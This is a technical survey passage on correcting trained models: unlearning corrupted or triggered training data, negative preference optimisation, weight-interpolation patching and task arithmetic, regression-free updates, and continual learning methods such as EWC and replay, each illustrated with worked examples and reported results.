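Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain more generally why retraining removes some corruptions and not others. Besides the share of bad records found, they consider how regular the corruption is. Random labelling mistakes have nothing in common, so the network has to memorise each one, and a mistake that nobody finds mostly affects its own image. A trigger is a pattern that the network can learn from a few examples and apply to new images, so it can relearn the trigger from the few examples left in the data.

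This also predicts where other methods fail. Potion, a successor to SSD designed for triggers, looks for a small group of parameters responsible for the damage. Random mistakes are not stored in one small group of parameters, and Potion ruined the models when Schoepf and colleagues tried it on such mistakes.

The paper's own method, REM, is designed to control where the network stores the corruption, because the remaining data will teach it again. REM first adds new neurons to the trained network. It then uses negative preference optimisation, described below, to suppress the known bad labels in the original part. Next it trains the enlarged network on all the data to repair the damage. During this step, every known bad record passes through the same small set of new neurons, which gives the network an easy place to store the corruption, including what it learns from the bad records that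 nobody found. Finally, REM discards the new neurons.

The table shows average results for a small network on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images. The averages cover random mistakes, swapped labels and a trigger, with 10 to 100 per cent of the bad images identified.

| Method | Corrupted images given the right label (%) | Accuracy on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.3 | 89.9 |
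| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| Retraining without the identified images | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 64.8 | 87.6 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Gradient ascent, which Goel and colleagues had not included, did surprisingly well on average but failed completely on some types of corruption. A developer who doesn't know which type of corruption occurred therefore can't rely on it.

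Two later methods relax other assumptions. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, correct a model without any of its training data. The developer has to know the type of corruption and recreate it on a small set of other images, for example by adding the trigger and the attacker's label. Fine-tuning on these images makes the fault worse and changes the parameters from θ to θ_bad. The method then moves the original parameters the other way:

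θ_new = θ − α(θ_bad − θ)

For a trigger, α is the smallest value tried that brings the attack's success rate on the recreated images to 1 per cent. Mozafari and colleagues report that the method nearly eliminates triggers with little loss of accuracy, and recovers much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. It needs no bad record from the training set, but it requires a correct diagnosis, which Goel and colleagues did not assume.

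*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen et al., 2026) presents RELOAD, which takes one gradient step away from the forget set, resets the parameters most closely tied to it and fine-tunes on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected images when only 10 per cent of the poisoned images had been identified. This is a little puzzling, because the fine-tuning data still includes the other 90 per cent. Bad Teacher, another unlearning method, did better on poisoned CIFAR-100 but needed much more computation.

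All these results come from image classifiers with a fixed list of labels. At least for these simple corruptions, knowing only some of the causes is no longer the near-total obstacle it was in 2024. But nobody has shown that the same methods would find and remove, say, every outdated quiz answer in a large language model.

### Pushing an answer away

For language models, the usual starting point is gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary training step and so increases the loss on the forget set:

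θ′ = θ + η∇L

The loss on one answer is −log p, where p is the answer's probability. Training lowers this loss toward a minimum of zero, at p = 1, but raising it has no end point, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) adds that the model can raise the loss by making any other output more probable.

A small example shows what this does. A network gives each possible answer a score s, and the probabilities are proportional to eˢ. If we treat the scores themselves as the parameters, one step of gradient ascent against an answer y changes them as follows:

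s_y becomes s_y − η(1 − p_y)

s_j becomes s_j + ηp_j for every other answer j

Suppose a model trained before the decree is asked for the capital of Equatorial Guinea. It gives a probability of 90 per cent to "Malabo", 8 per cent to "Bata", the main city on the mainland, and 2 per cent to "Ciudad de la Paz", the right answer. We run gradient ascent against "Malabo" with η = 5. After three steps, "Malabo" has fallen to 0.2 per cent and "Ciudad de la Paz" to 0.7 per cent, while "Bata" has risen to 99.1 per cent.

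The second formula explains this result. Each alternative rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable one increases its lead over the others. Ren calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger when the answer being suppressed is already improbable. The first formula explains why gradient ascent is hard to stop in time. A fourth step would lower the score for "Malabo" by almost 5 again, even though the model almost never gives that answer any more. In a real network, the scores depend on parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so these unnecessary steps damage its other behavior.

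Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat, models under gradient ascent soon produced gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is based on a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but it uses only the worse ones. For one answer, its loss is:

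L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

Here p_ref is the probability that the model gave the answer at the start, and β is a setting. Training minimises this loss, which can't fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.9, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 when p has fallen to 0.09, and 0.02 when p is 0.009, so the updates weaken as the answer becomes less likely. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. A model trained with NPO and ordinary training on the retain set wrote fluent sentences with wrong details when asked about what it was supposed to forget.

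### What comes instead

For a single answer, the weight changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. NPO is therefore much safer than gradient ascent but gives the model no more information about what to output instead.

When unlearning suppresses an answer, the model often gives the same answer in other words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used gradient ascent and NPO to remove facts about invented authors from Llama 3.2 1B. Asked in which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes her books, the original model answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 98 to 6 per cent, but the model then answered, "She mainly writes in English." After gradient ascent, the model responded to a question about another author by only repeating the word "always", which the standard measures scored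 as perfect forgetting.

Li and colleagues respond by also suppressing the model's most likely answers, which removes many paraphrases. Triantafillou and colleagues question whether NPO had failed. A paraphrase may be acceptable if the aim was to remove one sentence's influence, since a retrained model might produce it too, but it is a clear failure if the aim was to remove the fact. In that case, the fix turns a method for removing a sentence's influence into one for removing a fact. When the target is a wrong answer, suppressing more of the likely answers may also suppress the right one.

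*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the best case for negative feedback. It argues that a model already gives plausible answers more probability, so ruling out each wrong answer leaves more for the right one. It cites work in which penalising wrong answers alone matched a standard method that also rewards right ones. The argument is convincing when the right answer is the runner-up. Had the model given "Ciudad de la Paz" 8 per cent and "Bata" 2, the same three steps would have corrected it. But a developer who has only the wrong answer can't tell whether the right one is the runner-up, and a model whose training data ended before the decree is unlikely to favour the new capital.

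*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that NPO steers a model towards a stable target without anyone specifying one. This suggests that the model is less likely to produce gibberish, but the target can still be wrong. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) specifies the target more directly, by giving the model plausible alternative answers while suppressing the old one. In its experiments, negative feedback alone could leave the model incoherent on the forgotten questions, and training on the alternatives alone did not remove the old knowledge. However, the alternatives only have to be plausible, not correct, because the purpose is to hide a fact.

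### Wrong on purpose

The gap between forgetting and correcting is widest in *Learning to Unlearn* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2023), where the goal is to make an image classifier forget individual photographs. A photograph x with label y counts as forgotten when the classifier gets it wrong, i.e. when f′(x) ≠ y.

Cha and colleagues choose this goal deliberately. A network retrained without a withdrawn photograph may still classify it correctly because it has seen similar ones, and they regard that as a possible leak. Data deletion would instead require the network to classify such a photograph correctly.

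Gradient ascent on the chosen photographs achieves the goal but ruins the classifier, so the method adds two protections. The first slightly alters copies of the photographs so that the old network assigns them to other classes, then trains the new network to classify those copies the same way. The second penalises changes to parameters that matter little for the chosen photographs. In nearly every test, accuracy on the chosen photographs fell to zero. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

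| Photographs to forget | Before (%) | Gradient ascent (%) | With both protections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 15.9 | 79.7 |
| 256 from CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 |
| 16 from ImageNet | 76.0 | 56.7 | 70.8 |
| 256 from ImageNet | 76.0 | 0.5 | 56.5 |

Cha and colleagues also checked whether the network assigned all the forgotten photographs to one class, which might reveal that they had been forgotten. They found no pattern in the wrong labels. This is good for privacy, though a confident mistake on an easy photograph could still look suspicious. It also makes the replacement label unpredictable, which is a problem for anyone who wants a correct answer.

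One of their experiments used a network that sorts faces into three age groups: under 20, 20 to 40, and over 40. If a 30-year-old asks to be forgotten, the method succeeds when the network puts this person in one of the other two groups, so anyone who relies on the output gets the wrong age group. With both protections, forgetting one face lowered test accuracy from 87.1 to 82.2 per cent, and forgetting 16 lowered it to 54.4 per cent.

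If a model labels a photograph of a cat "chair", changing the label to "table" would satisfy the condition f′(x) ≠ y. When the right label y* is known, Cha and colleagues instead require f′(x) = y*, which is the reliability condition of model editing. They tested this on photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of natural images that strong classifiers get wrong. In one test, plain fine-tuning corrected all 16 photographs but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 76.2 to 73.2 per cent. With 128 photographs, it again corrected them all, but accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent. Adding the altered copies kept accuracy at 72.4 per cent but left about a sixth of the 128 photographs uncorrected.

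## Patching a weak task or domain

When Cha and colleagues corrected 128 misclassified photographs, they treated each one as a separate mistake. A developer who patches the classifier would instead treat the photographs as a sample of the pictures it handles badly, and try to raise its accuracy on all such pictures. Ilharco and colleagues call the weak task the patching task, and the tasks on which the model should not get worse supported tasks. They judge both by average accuracy, so the output for any particular input matters little. They write that earlier work altered a model locally, on certain inputs, whereas they want one patch to teach a model dozens of classes of satellite image.

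Other researchers use "patch" more narrowly. In Transformer-Patcher, a patch is a single neuron added to correct a single mistake. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022), it is a written rule for how the model should treat a certain kind of input.

### Blending old and new weights

Ilharco and colleagues tested their method, PAINT ("patching with interpolation"), mainly on CLIP. They counted a task as weak if a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features for that task beat CLIP itself by more than ten percentage points. Nine tasks qualified, including recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs and car models.

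The method has two steps. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on the weak task, which turns the old weights θ_old into θ_new. The final layer, which CLIP computes from the written descriptions, stays fixed, so the model can still sort pictures into any classes that someone describes. The second step blends the two sets of weights:

θ_patch = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, α = 0.4 gives 0.24. To choose α, PAINT measures the accuracy of different blends on held-out images from both the patching task and a supported task, and keeps the blend with the highest average of the two accuracies.

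Suppose the old weights score 76 per cent on digits and 75.5 on ImageNet, the fine-tuned weights score 99 and 72, and an equal blend scores 97 and 75. The averages are 75.75, 85.5 and 86, so the blend has the highest average. It scores two points lower than the fine-tuned weights on digits but three points higher on ImageNet.

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so blending the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that their blends work because CLIP is large, uses a suitable architecture and has already trained on 400 million images. They also tried stopping the fine-tuning early, using smaller steps and penalising movement away from the old weights. These methods produced much the same trade-offs between the two tasks, but each new trade-off required another training run, while PAINT allows every α to be tested after a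 single run.

PAINT raised the accuracy of a large version of CLIP on the nine tasks by 15 to 60 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point. The results were similar when other collections of photographs replaced ImageNet as the supported task. Fine-tuning changed the direction of the weights less in larger models, which may be why those models were easier to patch.

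Ilharco and colleagues compared three ways of patching all nine tasks in one model, using an average score that weights the weak tasks and ImageNet equally. Joint patching pools the data and runs the procedure once. It came within half a point of using a separate specialised model for each task. Sequential patching takes the tasks one after another, starting each time from the last patched model, and did nearly as well on large models. On a small version of CLIP, it raised the average by 11 points over the unpatched model, whereas fine-tuning on the tasks in sequence without blending lowered it by 4.6 points. Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy for each task and then blends all the copies. It did worst of the three, though still better than no patch.

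### Gains on classes outside the training data

Patching a model on some classes of a task can also improve its accuracy on the others. Ilharco and colleagues split the classes of each weak task at random into two halves, patched CLIP on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the held-out classes rose in all nine cases, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, it rose from 79.9 to 87.2 per cent.

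Gains also carried over between datasets. Patching on photographs of house numbers raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.4 to 93.2 per cent. The effect was harmful in one of eight such tests, where patching on EuroSAT lowered accuracy on another collection of satellite images by 1.3 points.

The counting test is perhaps the clearest sign that patching can teach a model a skill. CLIP is bad at counting objects in a picture, so Ilharco and colleagues patched it on pictures of 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects. Its accuracy on pictures of 3, 7 or 10 objects rose from 59 to over 99 per cent.

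### Adding and subtracting tasks

In a follow-up paper, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the change made by fine-tuning a name of its own. A task vector is the difference between the weights after and before:

τ = θ_new − θ_old

PAINT's blend is the same as θ_old + ατ, so it adds a fraction of one task vector. Written this way, the formula suggests other operations. A developer can add the vectors of several tasks, or subtract one to make the model worse at a task:

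θ′ = θ_old + λ(τ₁ + τ₂) or θ′ = θ_old − λτ

Ilharco and colleagues chose the scale λ using held-out data, as in PAINT. When they added the vectors of two image tasks to CLIP, the combined model kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight tasks, the best model kept 91.2 per cent. Vectors for different tasks were close to orthogonal (pointing in largely unrelated directions), which may explain why they interfered so little with each other.

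Subtracting a task's vector from CLIP lowered its accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent on average, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5 to 72.9. Gradient ascent lowered task accuracy further, to 3.9 per cent, but it also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3 per cent. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, on toxic comments and then subtracting the resulting vector from the original model reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

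Subtracting a task removes a behaviour. This works well for toxicity because almost any harmless sentence is an acceptable replacement. Subtraction doesn't correct a misread traffic sign, because a classifier that has lost the ability to read signs gives wrong labels.

Later work has confirmed the basic numbers. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated the subtraction test on CLIP and got 20.6 per cent accuracy on the unwanted tasks and 72.7 per cent on ImageNet. Adding eight tasks to one model gave about 90 per cent of the specialised models' accuracy. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the fine-tuned models must all start from the same pre-trained weights.

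Results are much weaker when the fine-tuned models were not made for clearly separate tasks. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged publicly available fine-tuned versions of four language models, using twelve versions of each, some with overlapping or conflicting purposes. They tested six merging methods on 16 benchmarks. Plain addition of task vectors was the only method that reliably beat the original model, even though several of the newer methods were designed to reduce interference between tasks. Its average gain was generally below one percentage point.

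Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, challenge the practice of using held-out data only to choose the scale, because any choice of scales restricts the new model to sums of the existing task vectors. They used the same data to train the combined model's weights directly, and this consistently beat the best scales they could find. For a small CLIP model with nine tasks, the training raised the combined model's accuracy by 9 to 20 points. Almost all of the gain came from changes that no combination of the task vectors could have produced.

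Subtraction has a similar weakness, because the vector for an unwanted task also contains directions that the model needs for other tasks. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) estimate which directions the unwanted and remaining data share, and subtract less along those. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by removing groups of five related classes, such as trees. Accuracy on the remaining test images was 72.8 per cent after plain subtraction and 79.3 per cent with their method, compared with 80.5 per cent for a model retrained without the five classes.

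They also tried to remove individual images. When they tried to make the model forget half the pictures of each kind of tree, it got worse at both halves alike. When they chose training images at random, their method changed almost nothing, because it removes what a set of examples has in common, and a random set has little in common.

### One instance in an average

The same property makes patching a poor way to correct one answer. If a developer fine-tunes CLIP on a single misread 4, there are no other examples to hold out, so the developer has to use that 4 both to train the model and to choose α. Accuracy on this "task" is then either 0 or 100 per cent. The average will usually be highest near the smallest α at which the model reads the 4 correctly, because a larger α tends to reduce accuracy on ImageNet. The patched model therefore only just reads the 4 correctly, and the procedure gives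 no evidence that it reads any other 4 better.

The experiments of Yang and colleagues do not remove this difficulty. Direct training beat choosing scales even with one example per class, but their nine tasks have more than 800 classes in total, so it still needed hundreds of labelled images.

A single instance hardly affects accuracy on a proper held-out set. After the patch on house numbers, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 76.4 to 93.2 per cent. The standard test set has 10,000 digits, so the number of errors fell from 2,360 to 680. At one extreme, the patch corrected 71 per cent of the original errors and introduced none. At the other, it corrected all of them and introduced 680 new ones. We can't tell from the two accuracies which is closer to the truth, or whether the model now correctly reads the 4 that somebody complained about.

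The same side effect can also count as a success in patching and a failure in model editing. The rise of 7.3 points on satellite classes outside the training data is a success for patching. If the goal had been to change the label of one satellite image, most of the same changes would fall outside the edit scope and violate locality, at least under Sinitsin and colleagues' measure, which counts every changed prediction whether it was right or wrong.

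### Answers that an update breaks

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) counts the newly broken cases directly. It calls an input a negative flip if the old model gets it right and the new model gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse happens. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so a small change can hide a large number of both.

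Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each classified 78.3 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If half of those differences were right answers becoming wrong and half were the reverse, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of the images without changing overall accuracy. Even updating from AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, to a far more accurate network turned about 3 per cent of all answers from right to wrong.

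Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 points, but the new version got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong. One of these asked for the loudest animal on Earth, and the answer changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey.

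The models had to choose an option without first writing out their reasoning, so some of the old right answers were probably lucky guesses. On a set of school mathematics problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning, only 31 of 1,196 right answers became wrong. The updates were complete new versions of the models, which change far more than a patch does. PAINT mainly reports accuracy, which shows only the net change. A loss of half a point on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images means 250 fewer right answers overall, but perhaps many more became wrong while other answers were corrected.

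An update is regression-free if it causes no negative flips. This is stricter than the condition for patching, because new right answers can't make up for broken ones. It is looser than locality, since it lets the model correct other mistakes or replace one wrong answer with another. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) treats the absence of negative flips as a constraint on training, then relaxes the constraint into a penalty because it is too hard to enforce exactly.

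Yan and colleagues had used a penalty of this kind. Their method, focal distillation, adds a term to the usual loss for each training record:

(a + b · r) · D(new, old)

D measures how far the new model's output is from the old model's. r is 1 if the old model got the record right and 0 if it got it wrong, and a and b are settings. Training therefore pushes the new model hardest to match the old one where the old one was right. When Yan and colleagues retrained a classifier of the same design, this method cut negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent of all test images and left the error rate almost unchanged.

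Blending weights can also reduce negative flips. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied text classifiers that receive new training data, such as those that identify what a user wants from a voice assistant. They fine-tuned the old model on the old and new data together, then moved its weights part of the way back to their old values. They used the same formula as PAINT, but sought a blend that had fewer negative flips and matched the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on all the data. In the best cases, they cut negative flips to a third without losing accuracy.

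*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that a classifier that protects its old classes too strongly may fail to learn new ones properly. Teaching a model to say that it can't answer involves a similar tradeoff, because the model may abstain on questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets the threshold for abstaining by checking how many previously right answers would be lost on held-out images.

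None of these methods guarantees how a model will behave on untested inputs. But a developer can keep a list of the reported instance and any others that matter, and test the model on them after every update.

### When one mistake reveals many

Patching is better than editing when the bad instance reflects a weakness across the whole task. A developer who receives a complaint about a misread handwritten 4 can test the model on a hundred other handwritten digits. If it gets 24 of them wrong, as we would expect at 76.4 per cent accuracy, editing the 4 is almost pointless. Correcting the standard test set alone would take about 2,360 edits, and new digits would need more. A patch trained on a few thousand labelled images can improve the model on digits outside its training data. If the model still misreads the reported 4 afterwards, the developer can edit it separately.

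This works because all 4s have something in common. A model fine-tuned on a thousand people's birthdays will be no better at the next person's, because birthdays share no such pattern. Recent changes of capital city are also mostly separate facts. A patch might teach a model to be more careful about dates, but it can't supply the name of a capital that is missing from both the old and new training data.

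A developer who knows what causes the errors can sometimes generate training data instead of collecting real examples. Researchers already knew that writing in a picture can mislead CLIP, as with the household objects labelled "iPod", so Ilharco and colleagues used a program to print wrong class names on thousands of ordinary pictures and patched CLIP on those. On 110 real photographs of objects with notes attached, accuracy rose by 41 points, although the patch had not covered those objects' classes. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

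Murty and colleagues let the developer state the cause in words. Their model judged whether reviews were positive, and it misunderstood slang such as "the tacos were the bomb". A developer could add the rule "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Each rule has a condition c and a consequence q, and the model's new output for a text x is:

g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x)

Here g is the estimated probability that the condition applies, I is the prediction when the model takes the consequence into account, and f is the original prediction. Suppose f gives the taco review a 20 per cent chance of being positive, I gives it 95 per cent, and g is 0.9. The combined prediction is then 87.5 per cent. For a report that police found a bomb in a restaurant, g should be close to zero, which leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

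Murty and colleagues trained g and I in advance on artificial rules and reviews. Many of these contained invented words, such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model could learn the meaning only from the rule. Developers could then add or remove rules without further training.

A handful of rules raised accuracy on reviews containing slang from 89.1 to 93.2 per cent and kept it at 100 per cent on a control set that used the same words in their ordinary senses. Directly replacing slang words, such as "bomb" with "good", lowered accuracy on the control set to 88.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on 16 labelled reviews matched the rules on slang but also lowered accuracy on the control set. In two other tests, fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match between one and seven rules.

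Unlike a single corrected example, a written rule specifies where it applies, but the model still has to recognise those cases. In one test, the model had to decide from a sentence whether two people were married. Seven rules together raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed couples and false alarms, from 65.5 to 72.9. Used alone, six of the seven lowered the score, in the worst case to 49.4, because g, the model's estimate of whether a rule applies, was often high when the rule did not apply. A developer who wrote one rule to fix one mistake would therefore probably have made this model worse. With all seven available, the model used only the rule with the highest g, which was more often a suitable one.

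## Continual learning and streams of corrections

A developer who patches a model on handwritten digits this month may have to patch it on traffic signs next month, and the second patch can undo the first. Continual learning deals with this problem.

Two conditions usually make the problem hard. First, the data distribution changes over time, so the newest records do not represent everything the model has to handle. If the distribution stayed the same, ordinary training on each new batch would cause much less forgetting. Second, the developer has limited access to past data, for example because storage is limited or people have withdrawn their records. With all the past data, the developer could retrain on everything, which takes a lot of compute but is reliable.

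Most researchers apply the second condition very strictly. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) examined 77 continual learning papers from conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited how much data could be stored, and most stored no raw records. More than half did not mention how much computation their methods needed, although saving computation is a main reason not to retrain.

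A model is stable if it keeps what it has learnt and plastic if it learns readily from new data, and improving one often reduces the other. Verwimp and colleagues describe a 2021 example in which a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 performed poorly on articles from the next two years. Further training on the new articles reduced its perplexity on them by 10 per cent but raised it by 5 per cent on the earlier years, so the update made the model worse overall if every year counts equally.

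### Penalties and replay

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, protects the parameters that matter most for earlier data. It minimises:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on the earlier data depend on parameter i. To estimate it, the developer computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability for each earlier record, squares it and averages the results.

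Suppose the new data would move two parameters from 0 to 1, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)² for each, and λ is 1. The minimum for each parameter is then at 1/(1 + F), where F is its importance. The first parameter, with an importance of 9, moves only to 0.1, while the second, with an importance of 0.25, moves to 0.8.

After computing F, the developer can discard the old data and keep only each parameter's old value and importance. But the penalty treats parameters separately and assumes their importance stays the same as the model changes, so it protects old abilities less well after large changes.

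Experience replay keeps some of the old records instead. A simple version works as follows:

1. Keep a sample of past records in a memory.
2. When a new batch arrives, draw a few records at random from the memory.
3. Train the model on the new batch and the drawn records together.
4. Add the new records to the memory, and drop some old ones if it is full.

A variant called maximally interfered replay replays the old records whose loss would rise most if the model were trained on the new batch. To find them, it trains a trial copy of the model on that batch, then compares the losses of the copy and the current model on a pool of stored records.

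### Is editing a kind of continual learning?

Verwimp and colleagues argue that model editing can "at least partly" be recast as continual learning. They observe that developers keep finding mistakes and outdated facts after training. A correction should leave other knowledge intact. Retraining from scratch on corrected data would work, but it takes a great deal of computation and requires access to all the earlier data. Developers therefore need a way to keep fixing mistakes with less computation and without making the model forget other knowledge, which is more or less the aim of continual learning.

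These premises are reasonable, but the conclusion depends on what data the developer has. Verwimp and colleagues describe a process in which discovering a failure prompts someone to collect more data on similar cases. A developer who has done that is patching a weak task rather than a single bad instance. Verwimp and colleagues also acknowledge that edits are typically fewer and less related to one another than the new data in other continual learning problems.

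The argument also combines two reference models. One is a model retrained on corrected data, which is treated as the ideal but requires a lot of compute. The other is the original model, whose outputs an edit must preserve outside its neighbourhood. A retrained model would not preserve them all, since even two classifiers with the same design and data can disagree on a tenth of ImageNet images.

A more basic objection is that a single example gives a continual learning method no information about which other answers should change. These methods reduce the average loss on a sample of new data, in the hope that the model will do well on other data from the same source. But a single question with its new answer could have come from many sources, such as questions about capitals or questions about Equatorial Guinea.

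A soft penalty also does not guarantee the correction. EWC minimises a sum, so the result may still be a wrong answer to the new question if the right one would require large changes to important parameters. If the first parameter in the small example had to reach 0.5 before the answer changed, the correction would fail. The developer could lower λ until it succeeded, but that would weaken the protection for everything else. ROME instead makes the new value a constraint that the solution must meet.

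New tasks also seldom contradict old ones. Learning to read traffic signs, for example, does not require a new label for any handwritten digit. A correction, however, always contradicts the old model's output, and if a fact has changed, it contradicts old training records too. Replay might then train the model on both "Malabo" and "Ciudad de la Paz" as answers to the same question. EWC has a similar problem because F assigns high importance to the parameters behind "Malabo", which protects the answer that the developer wants to replace. The developer can find and remove outdated records from a replay memory, but F combines all the old records into one number per parameter.

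This last objection does not apply to every error. A classifier can label a 4 as a 9 even if no training record has that wrong label. Some continual learning research also covers concept drift, in which the right labels change. Overall, the objections show that continual learning methods need changes before they can correct a single instance, which is compatible with the claim's cautious wording.

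An early experiment suggests that at least the idea of replay carries over to model editing. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, trained GPT-J on 10,000 false facts from CounterFact together. For each fact, they added 15 versions of the prompt with random text in front and 20 other facts that should stay the same. Adding the unedited facts raised locality from 38 to 72 per cent, close to MEMIT's 74, and the overall editing score was slightly higher than MEMIT's.

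But the model's free text became very repetitive, and a measure of its variety fell from 622 to 352. Replaying short facts had protected the model's knowledge of short facts but not its ability to write fluently. The measure recovered to 609 only when Gangadhar and Stratos also trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

### Training a model on its own errors

A few thousand corrections may come close to forming a distribution, although a single example does not. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, studied this case with BART-base, a small language model they had trained to find answers in a passage of text. They gave it 100 batches of 64 questions. The first batch resembled the training data, but the share of familiar questions fell by a tenth with each batch, and questions from other collections replaced them in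 changing proportions. After each batch, the model received the right answers only to the questions it had got wrong.

Let f_t be the model after batch t, Q_t the questions in that batch and E_t those that the previous model got wrong. D is the original training data, H a set of held-out questions from the same sources as the stream, and Acc stands for accuracy. Lin and colleagues used five measures:

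Error-fixing rate: Acc(f_t, E_t)

Retention of the original data: Acc(f_t, D)

Retention of the stream: Acc(f_t, all questions before batch t)

Cumulative success: 1 − (number of errors before batch t) / (number of questions before batch t)

Generalisation: Acc(f_t, H)

The error-fixing rate is reliability measured over a batch of corrections. Cumulative success counts each question when it first arrives, so it comes closest to what users experience. None of the five metrics tests whether individual answers stay the same, so newly corrected answers can mask newly broken ones, as in patching.

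The table gives percentages. The error-fixing rate is an average over all batches, and the other figures are from the end of the stream. The last row adds a penalty on all parameter changes, without EWC's weights.

| Method | Errors fixed at once | Original data | Past questions | Success so far | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 80.3 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 31.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the errors | 97.4 | 66.2 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 |
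| EWC | 97.5 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| Random replay | 96.7 | 78.1 | 86.5 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
| Maximally interfered replay | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.4 | 55.9 | 51.3 |
| The same with a penalty | 96.2 | 79.5 | 90.0 | 57.5 | 52.7 |

Plain fine-tuning fixed nearly every error immediately, but the model later forgot many of the fixes and much of the original data. EWC did best on held-out questions but preserved performance on the original data only slightly better than fine-tuning did. Replay preserved performance on both the original data and past questions. Both scores ended above their averages for the whole stream with maximally interfered replay and below them with random replay.

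Every method left some errors unfixed, even immediately after training on them. With plain fine-tuning, the model got about 3,000 of the 6,400 questions wrong when they first arrived, and about 80 of those were still wrong right after the update. That is a good result for continual learning, but in model editing each of the 80 would count as a failure.

The methods also differed little in their success on new questions, so retaining old corrections better did little to prevent new mistakes. All of them raised the success rate from 35 per cent to between 53 and 58 per cent, which left the model wrong on more than two questions in five even after thousands of corrections.

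Lin and colleagues also trained the original model once on all of its errors together with part of the original data. This model scored 83.8 per cent on the original data, 93.8 on the past questions and 56.2 on the held-out ones, somewhat better than any method that worked through the stream in order. The replay methods could also draw on the entire original training set, although access to past data is usually limited. Full access was possible with a question-answering set of moderate size, but the developer of a large language model may have no access to the data behind it.

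### One edit at a time, or all of them repeatedly

Sequential editing applies many edits to the same model one after another. After a thousand edits, the model should give all thousand new answers and still do everything else as well as before. *LadderEdit* (2026) describes these requirements with two terms from continual learning: plasticity for new edits, and stability for earlier edits and unrelated knowledge. It adds that the model must remain efficient to run after thousands of updates, which matters for methods that store every edit separately.

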